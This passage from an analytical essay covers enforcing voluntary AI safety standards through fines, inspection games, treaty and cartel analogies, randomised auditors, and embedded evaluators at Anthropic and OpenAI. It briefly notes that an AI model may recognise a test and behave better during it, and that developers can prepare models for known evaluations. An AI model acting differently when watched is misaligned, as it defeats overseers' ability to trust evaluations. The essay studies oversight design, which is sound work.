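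The same doubt applies to the Montreal Protocol. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had cut CFCs in the late 1980s by more than the treaty then required, which suggests that they were acting in their own interest. This criticism is fair for the early years but less convincing for the later ones, when members replaced a 50 percent cut with a near-total ban and stayed in the treaty.

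Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that the codes emerged only in industries that the public or government considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Such industries expect stricter laws if they do nothing, so their experience may be a poor guide to how a code would fare once that threat had passed.

A better test of a code or treaty than its survival is whether members do something costly that similar non-members do not. Responsible Care failed this test on pollution. INPO and the Montreal Protocol cannot be fully tested this way because almost everyone joined, leaving few non-members for comparison.

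### Where AI developers stand

The White House accord of September 2026 resembles Responsible Care in that it prescribes procedures without setting a limit on risk. Its auditors are to do more than check that a management system exists, but the company chooses what the controls are meant to achieve. AI also has no equivalent of the public pollution reports that King and Lenox used to detect the chemical industry's failure, so if the accord had no effect, outsiders might never be able to prove it.

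AI developers resemble nuclear companies in that there are few of them, they hold most of the relevant expertise, and they all have much to lose from a disaster at any one of them. But an AI version of INPO would be harder to run. Nuclear companies could lend each other inspectors because they did not compete for customers, and they worked at fixed sites with a few known designs. The oil spill commission feared that drilling companies would be less willing to open their operations to one another, since their technology changed constantly and contained trade secrets, and that cooperation might bring antitrust accusations. All of these concerns apply to AI developers, which compete directly. The accord also has no equivalent of the NRC, or of the meeting where chief executives hear one another's grades.

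Limits on the sale of advanced chips could serve the same purpose as the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, since only a few suppliers make the chips needed to train large models. Like CFC producers, AI developers also depend on access to foreign markets. But illegal foam production went unnoticed for years even though it released gas that stations in other countries could sample. A hidden training run releases no such gas, so a breach involving a company's unreleased models would be much harder to detect.

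Volkswagen's fraud is the closest parallel for testing before release. A developer that knows what evaluators will ask can prepare a model for those questions, or give evaluators a version with more safeguards than the one its customers or staff will use. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it, even if nobody intended it to. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can examine it in ordinary use, as the West Virginia engineers did with Volkswagen's cars, but they cannot do this with a model that a company uses only internally.

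## How much detection and punishment compliance requires

Volkswagen's case suggests that a penalty deters a company only to the extent that the company expects to pay it. The example of the six developers that split a market worth 60 can show how large the penalty and the chance of paying it need to be.

When all six comply, each gets 10. One that defects in secret gets 13.25, a gain of 3.25. Suppose an inspector finds and proves a breach with probability *p*, the detection probability, and the defector then pays a fine *F*. On average a defector pays *p* × *F*, so it does better to comply if *pF* is greater than 3.25. The fine needed therefore depends on the chance of detection:

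| Detection probability | Fine needed if the other five comply | Fine needed if the other five defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 65 | 47 |
| 10% | 32.5 | 23.4 |
| 25% | 13 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 4.7 |

The values in the last column are lower because a developer gains only 2.34 by defecting when its rivals all defect too. At a detection probability of 25 percent, a fine of 10 would deter a developer whose rivals were all defecting, but not one whose rivals were all complying. If premise 2 is true, a fixed fine that deters defection when most developers defect can become too small as more of them comply.

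Doubling the fine deters a company that cares only about its average payoff as much as doubling the chance of detection. Because inspections cost money and fines do not, the economist Gary Becker suggested, in Spengler's summary, combining the highest possible penalty with the least possible detection. But a fine of 32.5 is more than three times what a complying developer earns in a period. A company that cannot pay it will treat it as a smaller fine, and a court or government may be unwilling to bankrupt a major developer over one skipped test.

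### Taking the defector's whole share

A penalty based on what the defector earned grows with the incentive to defect. Suppose a detected defector forfeits its whole market share for that period. A lone defector's share is 13.85, and it suffers accident harm of 0.6 whether or not it is caught. It should comply if (1 − *p*) × 13.85 − 0.6 is less than 10, which holds when the probability of detection, *p*, is above about 23 percent.

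If the other five defect, the developer's share from defecting is only 10, and its payoff from complying is 4.06. Accidents now reduce a defector's payoff by 3.6. The condition becomes (1 − *p*) × 10 − 3.6 < 4.06, so *p* must again be above about 23 percent. The threshold stays between 23 and 24 percent for any number of other defectors.

The threshold barely changes because defecting raises a developer's market share by about 40 percent whatever its rivals do. When they comply, defecting gains it more, but it also has more to forfeit. A penalty proportional to revenue can therefore remove the danger that premise 2 describes without being recalculated as compliance spreads.

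This works only if the penalty takes away everything the defector gained. Suppose the customers a defector wins by moving unsafely fast stay for a second period, so it gets a share of 13.85 twice, but the penalty takes only the first period's revenue. The detection probability must then exceed 51 percent. A developer that expects a lasting lead will think it worth losing a few months' revenue.

Repeated audits catch more breaches, but they do not reduce the fine needed to deter them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in a checked control 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32 percent in one audit and 69 percent over three yearly audits. But a developer that keeps a breach going for three years also collects up to three years of gains. If it gains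 3.25 a year until an auditor stops it, the fine must be about 10 whether it faces one audit or three. Raising the chance of detection within each audit would lower the necessary fine, for instance by checking the controls most likely to be faulty.

### When inspectors make mistakes

Inspectors also produce false positives. If *f* is the chance of one, a complying developer faces an expected penalty of *f* × *F*, and a defector faces *p* × *F*. Only the difference between the two deters defection, so the compliance condition becomes (*p* − *f*)*F* > 3.25.

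With a detection probability of 40 percent, a false-positive rate of 2 percent and a fine of 12, a complying developer expects to lose 0.24 to wrongful fines and is left with 9.76. A secret defector expects to lose 4.8 and is left with 8.45. Compliance is the better choice, even though a defector escapes detection 60 percent of the time.

*Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) separates the frequency of audits from their accuracy. An inspector who audits half the members in each period, misses one breach in five and wrongly finds one compliant member in 25 in breach would produce the 40 and 2 percent above. The paper's formula multiplies the audit rate by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If the error rates add up to 1 or more, no fine or audit rate can make compliance worthwhile, because a developer that complies is at least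 as likely to be fined as one that does not. An auditor who decided by tossing a coin would reach this limit, since each error rate would be one half.

Appeals can reduce false positives. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country accused of a breach could present further evidence at a hearing and then make a final written submission. But appeals take time, and guilty developers can use them too. If appeals cut false positives from 2 percent to zero but also cut the detection probability from 40 to 35 percent, the standard deters slightly less than before.

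### Complying and staying are separate decisions

All these calculations assume the developer remains a member. A developer that leaves openly can cut its safety work without paying a fine, and gets 13.25 if the other five keep complying. Staying and complying is worth 9.76, so leaving has to reduce the developer's payoff by at least 3.49 in some other way (the participation condition).

Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. Raising the fine from 12 to 50 makes secret defection much less attractive, but it also raises a complying member's expected loss from wrongful fines from 0.24 to 1. Staying is then worth 9, and leaving has to cost at least 4.25. Any audit fee that members pay raises that minimum by the same amount. Severe penalties and careless inspectors might therefore leave a standard with no members, and so no secret defectors. The same danger appears in Berentsen's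 doping model.

The Kyoto Protocol had this weakness. Its penalty for exceeding an emissions limit was a lower limit in the next period, which did not affect a country that left the treaty. In a lecture reported in IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014), the economist William Nordhaus said that countries dropped out one by one as cutting emissions became expensive, and that "there were no penalties for dropping out."

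The economist Scott Barrett has argued that participation is the harder problem, and that a treaty that can keep countries from staying out needs nothing more to enforce compliance. McEvoy and Stranlund reply that this is true only if members can monitor one another perfectly and at no cost, because then everyone notices a breach at once and can respond as if the country had left. If members can hide what they do, they can stay in the agreement and cheat, so the agreement has to deter cheating as well as staying out. AI developers do most of their testing in private, so they could cheat in this way.

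A deposit can solve part of the problem. *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* (McEvoy, 2025) considers using deposits to enforce a treaty when no outside body is strong enough to punish a sovereign state. If each developer paid a deposit of 12 on joining and lost it by breaking the rules or leaving, the enforcer would not have to collect money from an unwilling company, and members would have good reason to stay. But paying the deposit is voluntary, and a developer that expects a payoff of 13.25 outside and 9.76 inside would decline.

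### Inspectors respond to incentives too

So far the detection probability has been fixed. In practice an inspector decides how often to look, and may look less often when it expects to find nothing. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argues that ignoring this leads to serious mistakes about penalties. He calls the error the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who assumed he was alone until he found a footprint. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain, but police react to how much speeding there is.

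Suppose five developers are complying and the sixth is deciding whether to. The fine is 13, and an inspection always uncovers a breach. Each inspection costs the inspector 1, and a breach that it misses costs it 5, for instance in lost reputation. The payoffs are:

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer complies | Developer 10, inspector −1 | Developer 10, inspector 0 |
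| Developer defects | Developer 0.25, inspector −1 | Developer 13.25, inspector −5 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the developer complies and the inspections waste money, but once the inspector stops, the developer defects and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that both sides choose at random with particular probabilities. The inspector inspects 25 percent of the time, which makes defecting worth 13.25 − 0.25 × 13 = 10, the same as complying. The developer defects 20 percent of the time, which makes the inspector's average loss from not inspecting 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as the cost of an inspection.

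If the fine doubles to 26, the inspector needs to inspect only 12.5 percent of the time to keep the developer indifferent between complying and defecting. But the developer still defects 20 percent of the time, because its rate of defection depends only on the inspector's payoffs, which have not changed. At first the heavier fine deters some defection. The inspector then finds fewer breaches and inspects less often, until defection returns to its old level. Tsebelis proves that this happens in any game with this structure, and that rewarding compliance fails in the same way.

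He applies the argument to regulated industries and concludes that the way to reduce violations is to change the inspector's incentives instead. If each inspection cost 0.5 instead of 1, or if the inspector lost 10 instead of 5 for each missed breach, the developer would defect only 10 percent of the time. By this reasoning, revoking an AI auditor's licence after it misses a serious breach would improve compliance more than increasing the developer's fine.

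The result is controversial. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), William Bianco objects that inspectors and offenders meet repeatedly, and the exchange also concerns whether a two-player game is enough to describe crime. Tsebelis offers only indirect evidence, a 1978 review of crime research that found too little data to confirm that penalties deter crime at all.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports that inspectors in laboratory experiments inspect less when punishments are heavier, as Tsebelis predicts, but that offenders respond to the punishments more than they would in his equilibrium. A heavier fine would then reduce cheating, but by less than a calculation with a fixed detection probability suggests. The paper also cites Bova and colleagues, who found that incentives for vigilance decline in markets for AI auditing. An auditor has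 less reason to look carefully if it has found nothing wrong for several years, and less still if its clients would rather it found nothing.

### Binding the inspector

This trap arises only because the inspector inspects less once developers start to comply, so an inspector that cannot cut back avoids it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), which builds on Michael Maschler's work from the 1960s, analyses an inspector that announces its inspection rate in advance and is bound to keep to it. The inspector could decide when to inspect by using a roulette wheel or another random device whose odds the developer can verify.

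In the example, the bound inspector announces a rate of 25 percent, the same as before, or slightly above it to break the tie. The developer now complies all the time instead of 80 percent of the time, because it knows that good behaviour will not lead to fewer inspections. The inspector's average loss falls from 1 to 0.25, all of it from the inspections themselves, since there are no breaches to miss. The developer's payoff stays at 10.

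Tsebelis claimed that his equilibrium survives even when the police move first, because police who have deterred everyone will want to cut back on enforcement. This fits an inspector that can change its mind, so the disagreement is about whether the inspector can commit to an inspection rate. If it can, a heavier fine becomes useful again, and doubling the fine to 26 would let the inspector halve its visits and still get full compliance.

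A fixed number of inspections creates another difficulty. Von Stengel's inspector has fewer visits than periods, and the inspected party can count the visits. Under a binding schedule, the inspected party obeys as long as at least one visit remains, then breaks the rule in every later period in which it has something to gain. If an auditor could examine 3 of a developer's next 12 models and had used all three audits by the seventh, the developer could release the last five without any risk of an audit. Giving each model an independent 25 percent chance of being audited would require the same number of audits on average, and the developer could never be sure that a model would escape one.

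An inspector's commitment to a procedure can also secure compliance when inspections are imperfect. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) allow for false alarms and find that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party still obeys the rules if the inspector announces its procedure in advance.

### Retaliation in place of fines

When no inspector or court can fine a developer for defecting, other developers can still punish it by defecting too. As with the clauses that let a company lower its safety standards when a rival does, this threat works only on a developer that cares enough about the future. Economists measure this by the discount factor *δ*, the value of a payoff in the next period as a fraction of the same payoff now.

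If the other five notice a breach after *T* periods and then abandon the standard for good, the developer should comply when *δ* multiplied by itself *T* times is at least 0.47. The discount factor it needs rises with the delay:

| Periods before the others respond | Lowest discount factor at which complying pays |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.83 |

Rivals may also notice a breach at an unpredictable time. For a developer with a discount factor of 0.9, a 10 percent chance of discovery in each period is enough to make compliance the better choice. The required chance rises to about 23 percent at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 39 percent at 0.7. Patient companies can therefore sustain a standard even when they see little of each other's work, provided the losses from its collapse are permanent.

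Permanent collapse is a crude penalty, however. Every developer loses 3.6 per period, including the five that did nothing wrong. If each of the six developers has a 1 percent chance per period of being wrongly suspected while complying, the chance that at least one is suspected is about 6 percent per period, and the standard would collapse by mistake after about 17 periods on average. Shorter punishments limit the damage. With a discount factor of 0.9, two periods of retaliation would be enough to deter a breach that the others noticed after one period. In work on climate treaties, Harstad finds that investing in green technology makes countries less tempted to pollute, which can reduce the need for long and damaging punishments when monitoring is imperfect. A developer that had built cheap safety tests would likewise gain less by skipping them.

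The five innocent developers may also prefer not to carry out the threat. Each gets 8.63 if they keep complying despite one defector, but 6.40 if they all retaliate. A defector that expects them to forgive it therefore has less to fear. Game theorists call a threat "renegotiation-proof" if the players would not, as a group, prefer to drop it when the time came to carry it out. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) finds that treaties relying only on such threats can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

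### A race that ends

A breach can be punished only in a later period. If everybody knew which period would be the last, all six would defect in it, because no one could punish them afterward. A breach in the period before would then go unpunished too, since the others would defect in the last period anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

An uncertain end also weakens deterrence, but less severely. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each period that some developer wins the race outright and the existing market disappears. A discount factor of 0.9 then works like one of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is high enough to deter a breach if rivals notice it within two periods, but too low if they take four. With a 50 percent chance, the effective factor is 0.45, and retaliation fails to deter a breach even if rivals respond after one period.

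The winner's prize makes compliance harder to sustain. Suppose that the developer that wins the race receives an extra 200, and that chances of winning are proportional to speed. A lone defector's chance is 23 percent, compared with 17 percent for each developer when all comply. With a 20 percent chance of the race ending in that period, this adds 2.6 to the gain from defecting, raising it to 5.8. The effective discount factor needed for compliance rises from 0.47 to 0.62. If the prize were above about 470, a developer with an effective factor of 0.72 would defect even though its rivals would notice at once.

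Retaliation therefore does least to deter the developers who believe most strongly that the race will soon produce a permanent winner. A fine or the loss of a deposit before the race ends would still deter them, unless the prize was so large that they no longer cared about the money.

### Why some small groups hold together

Economists have also asked how large a group can stay together if members are free to leave and nobody punishes them. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied cartels, groups of companies that hold back production to keep prices high. A company outside the cartel always earns more than a member because it sells at the same high price without holding back. But a member's departure would lower the price, and in a small industry the member may lose more from the lower price than it would gain from producing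 more.

The paper defines two tests that later work on treaties adopted. A group is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. With a finite number of companies, some group always passes both tests. Starting with one member and adding companies until the next one would rather stay out will produce such a group. In the paper's worked example, the stable cartel has exactly three members in any industry of four or more companies, so the cartel matters less as the industry grows.

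Barrett found much the same for environmental treaties. A paper for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, illustrates his model with ten identical countries that choose how much pollution to cut. Those that sign choose the cuts that are best for the signatories as a group, so each signatory cuts more as more countries sign:

| Countries in the treaty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
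| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

A member of the group of three gets 4,600 and would get the same by leaving, so it has no reason to leave. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining but already gets 6,200 outside. The treaty therefore stops at three members and achieves only about 12 percent of the gains available from full cooperation. In this family of models, agreements with many members are stable only when cooperation would bring little benefit. That gives a theoretical reason to suspect, as with Responsible Care, that a code everyone follows may require very little.

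The figure of three depends on the model. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) uses a different one, in which each country either cooperates or does not, and finds that three countries are too many for some problems, while even 200 is a small number for others.

AI developers face a similar choice about whether to comply. For the six developers in the example, the same method gives the surprising result that a group of four, the smallest worth having, is stable, but a group of six is not. If one member left the group of four, the other three would get 6.20 each by continuing and 6.40 each by giving up the standard, so they would give it up. The member that left would then also get 6.40, instead of the 7.37 it would get by staying. If one member left the group of six, the other five would still get 8.63 each by continuing, so they would continue, and the defector would get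 13.25.

Full compliance is therefore less stable than partial compliance here, as the argument about voluntary standards claims, but for a different reason than the one in premise 2. A single departure makes a group of four collapse but has little effect on a group of six, so a member of the larger group can leave and still benefit from the others' restraint. The smaller group's stability is also fragile, because it depends on three developers giving up a standard over a difference of 0.2.

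McEvoy and Stranlund show that making members pay for inspections can enlarge the stable group. An agreement then needs more members to be worth having, so fewer agreements form, but those that do are larger. If each developer in the example paid an audit fee of 1, members of a group of four would get 6.37 each and would rather disband, so the smallest worthwhile group would have five members. With a fee above 2.23, all six developers would have to take part. Each would then know that leaving would end the standard, but the fee would use up most of the 3.6 that each gains from full compliance.

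### Climate clubs

Penalizing outsiders is a more reliable way to keep a large group together. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. Nordhaus distinguishes external penalties like this one, which use another relationship such as trade, from internal penalties, which use only the activity the agreement covers, such as responding to a polluter by polluting more. Countries that pollute more in response hurt themselves, while those that impose a small tariff usually gain from it.

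His model estimates what the United States would gain or lose each year by joining a club of high-income countries with a carbon price of $25 a ton:

| Tariff on outsiders | If the US joins | If the US stays out | Gain from joining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

Nordhaus then simulated the decisions of 15 regions under 44 combinations of tariff and carbon price. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At a carbon price of $25, a 3 percent tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. These results assume that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs, and Nordhaus proposes changing international trade law to forbid such retaliation.

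As with the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, staying out costs more as the club grows. The six developers could use the same mechanism. Suppose each member of a safety club can impose a loss of 1 on every developer outside, and that members expect to lose 0.24 to wrongful fines, as before:

| Other developers in the club | Gain from staying out, before the penalty | Penalty for staying out | Better choice |
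| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.49 | 5 | Join |
| 4 | 3.27 | 4 | Join |
| 3 | 3.07 | 3 | Stay out |
| 2 | 2.89 | 2 | Stay out |
| 1 | 2.73 | 1 | Stay out |
| 0 | 2.58 | 0 | Stay out |

The temptation to stay out still grows with membership, as premise 2 says, but the penalty grows faster. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which full membership and no membership are both stable. Someone therefore has to bring in five developers at about the same time, because a club of three would fall apart and the members of a club of four would be slightly better off outside until a fifth joined.

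The penalty also limits how much a club can demand. In Nordhaus's simulations with a carbon price of $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region. At medium tariffs, so many regions stayed out that the global average carbon price was lower than when the club asked for only $50.

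## Ways to detect breaches by AI developers

The chance that an inspector finds and proves a breach depends on what the inspector may look at, who pays for the inspection, and whether employees who know of a breach are willing to report it.

### What an inspector has to see

AI safety standards cover several kinds of conduct, and outsiders can check some far more easily than others:

| Conduct | What would show a breach | What outsiders can check | What requires access |
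| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model tests | The developer skipped a test, or ran it on a different version from the one it released | How the released model behaves, and whether a safety report came out on time | Original results, failed runs and the exact version tested |
| Training | Staff trained a model in a way the standard forbids, or kept going past a limit | Almost nothing | Training data, logs and versions of the model saved along the way |
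| Internal deployment | Staff used a model before its safeguards were ready, or without monitoring | Only incidents that reach somebody else's systems | Usage logs and monitoring records |
| Security | Too many people could copy the weights, or known flaws went unrepaired | Some weaknesses in systems connected to the internet | Access lists, security tests and records of break-ins |
| Decisions | Managers overruled a warning that the standard obliged them to act on | Usually nothing until a leak or a lawsuit | Emails, messages, minutes and interviews |

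The dispute over Google's Deep Think upgrade shows the limits of checking compliance from outside a company. The Midas Project could see that a safety report was missing, but it could not tell which model Deep Think was running on. An inspector with access to Google's deployment records could have found this out in minutes.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, testing a finished model cannot show whether the company's monitors cover everything its staff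 do with the model.

Proving a breach can also require evidence of what managers knew. If a policy lets a company release a model when it judges the risk acceptable, a harmful release breaks the policy only if the company believed the risk was unacceptable or never made the judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, therefore used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025.

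Access is of little use if a rule is too vague for an inspector to tell whether a company has broken it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, since companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. This objection is strongest for promises about acceptable risk, but an inspector can still establish whether a company ran a test, monitored a training run or restricted access to its weights.

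### Four kinds of inspector

| Inspector | Who chooses and pays | What the inspector sees | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer itself | The developer | Everything | It leaves out or softens what would hurt it |
| A hired auditor | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | The auditor wants to keep its client |
| Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company | The developer chooses, and either side may pay | Much of what employees see, within agreed limits | The developer narrows the access, removes evidence from the report or ends the arrangement |
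| Government examiners | The government chooses, and taxpayers or a levy on the industry pay | Whatever the law lets them demand | They lack expertise, or find faults and do not act |

Self-reporting takes little effort and can mislead without containing a false statement. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubled pace of progress is one of the conditions that can trigger Anthropic's promises to delay development. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the statement with the private version of the same report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied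 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the judgment was, and learned of it only because Anthropic had chosen to show METR a fuller version.

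A developer can hire an auditor for a second opinion, but the auditor is then paid by the company it is checking. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture could therefore lose a client and disrupt its own business if it wrote a damaging report. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet.

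The arrangement falls short of the terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Under those terms, evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer and take no payment that depends on their findings. They should also control what they publish, be protected from retaliation, and see as much as the developer's highly privileged employees.

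### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state requires plants in its most polluting industries to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested an alternative with the regulator's help.

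Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, whatever the report said.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

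Auditors under the old rules reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for fine soot and dust. The independent engineers found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they had invented them. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and were more truthful under the new ones, so incompetence cannot explain the false reports.

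The new rules lowered the plants' emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

By these figures, the old system caught fewer than one violator in eight. If an AI auditor did no better, the fine would have to be about 27 to deter a lone defector among the six developers in the earlier example, nearly three times what a complying developer earns in a period.

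The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund or the repeat visits. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could close them or have their water and electricity cut off.

### What Gujarat implies for the White House accord

Under the accord's plan, as in the old system in Gujarat, each company hires its own auditor and nobody rechecks the auditor's work. The board that receives the report also has less reason than a regulator to act on bad news.

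The companies could adopt most of the Gujarat rules without a new law. They could pay into a common fund and let the government's task force randomly choose each company's auditor from a list of qualified organisations. A second team could then repeat a sample of the tests. Each company would need a right to object to an auditor with ties to a competitor, but that right would have to be limited so that the company couldn't keep refusing until it got the auditor it wanted.

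Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, where an engineer could repeat a measurement with the same kind of instrument in the same chimney. At a conference session covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so a lottery would also have few auditors to choose from. An 80 percent fall in false reports would be too much to expect, especially where a standard sets no numerical limit. But the auditors' incentives would improve for the same reasons as in Gujarat.

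### Anthropic's pledge of employee-like access

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, including offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the essay, which gives evaluators the job of reporting incidents, examining how the company trains its models, and checking that it keeps its safety commitments.

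METR had been given access to AI companies' internal models and documents before, on more restrictive terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing.

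Anthropic's new terms for independent evaluators are better. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published by Anthropic on 15 October, announced that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove sensitive information in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

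METR's first large study under closer access took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could have helped other developers move faster.

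That reason is plausible, and the problem will recur because the records that show how fast a company is moving are often the ones its rivals would most like to see. The public must take METR's word for much of its conclusion. This may be good enough for a voluntary standard, since a rival deciding whether to keep complying mainly needs a verdict from someone it trusts.

Gyges argues that METR does not deserve that trust. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in the same building as some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the warning threshold is some evidence of independence, but it had little effect on Anthropic. METR's independence would be tested more if it found a breach that should delay a valuable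 model. Anthropic could then end METR's access, although its rivals would notice and draw conclusions from that.

### OpenAI's narrower programme

Sam Altman responded to Anthropic's pledge by promising evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI too. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Their terms differ from one another and from METR's at Anthropic:

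| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring data | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic removes sensitive information in set categories | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

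*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused, and OpenAI's board-level safety committee receives the full report. But the public will learn nothing directly about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the Hugging Face hack showed that such models can be dangerous.

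The rules on talking to employees are a greater obstacle to finding a breach. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further rule that Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

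Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that a manager skipped a required test. If the engineer is not on the list, OpenAI learns of the conversation before Apollo gets the details. If the engineer is on the list and the only evidence is what the manager said in a meeting, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could still disclose that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions, so readers would know that something had been left out, but not what it was.

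OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo agreed to the pilot on the understanding that it could publicly explain the limits of its work. Apollo's head of research soon did so, saying in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

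Mowshowitz thinks the programme may satisfy the White House accord but does not meet Altman's pledge. Altman set no deadline, and OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the pledge is unfulfilled but not clearly broken. Reviewers with even limited access can find problems that outsiders cannot. In October 2026, a METR review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI systems, and OpenAI then widened the monitoring.

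### Government examiners

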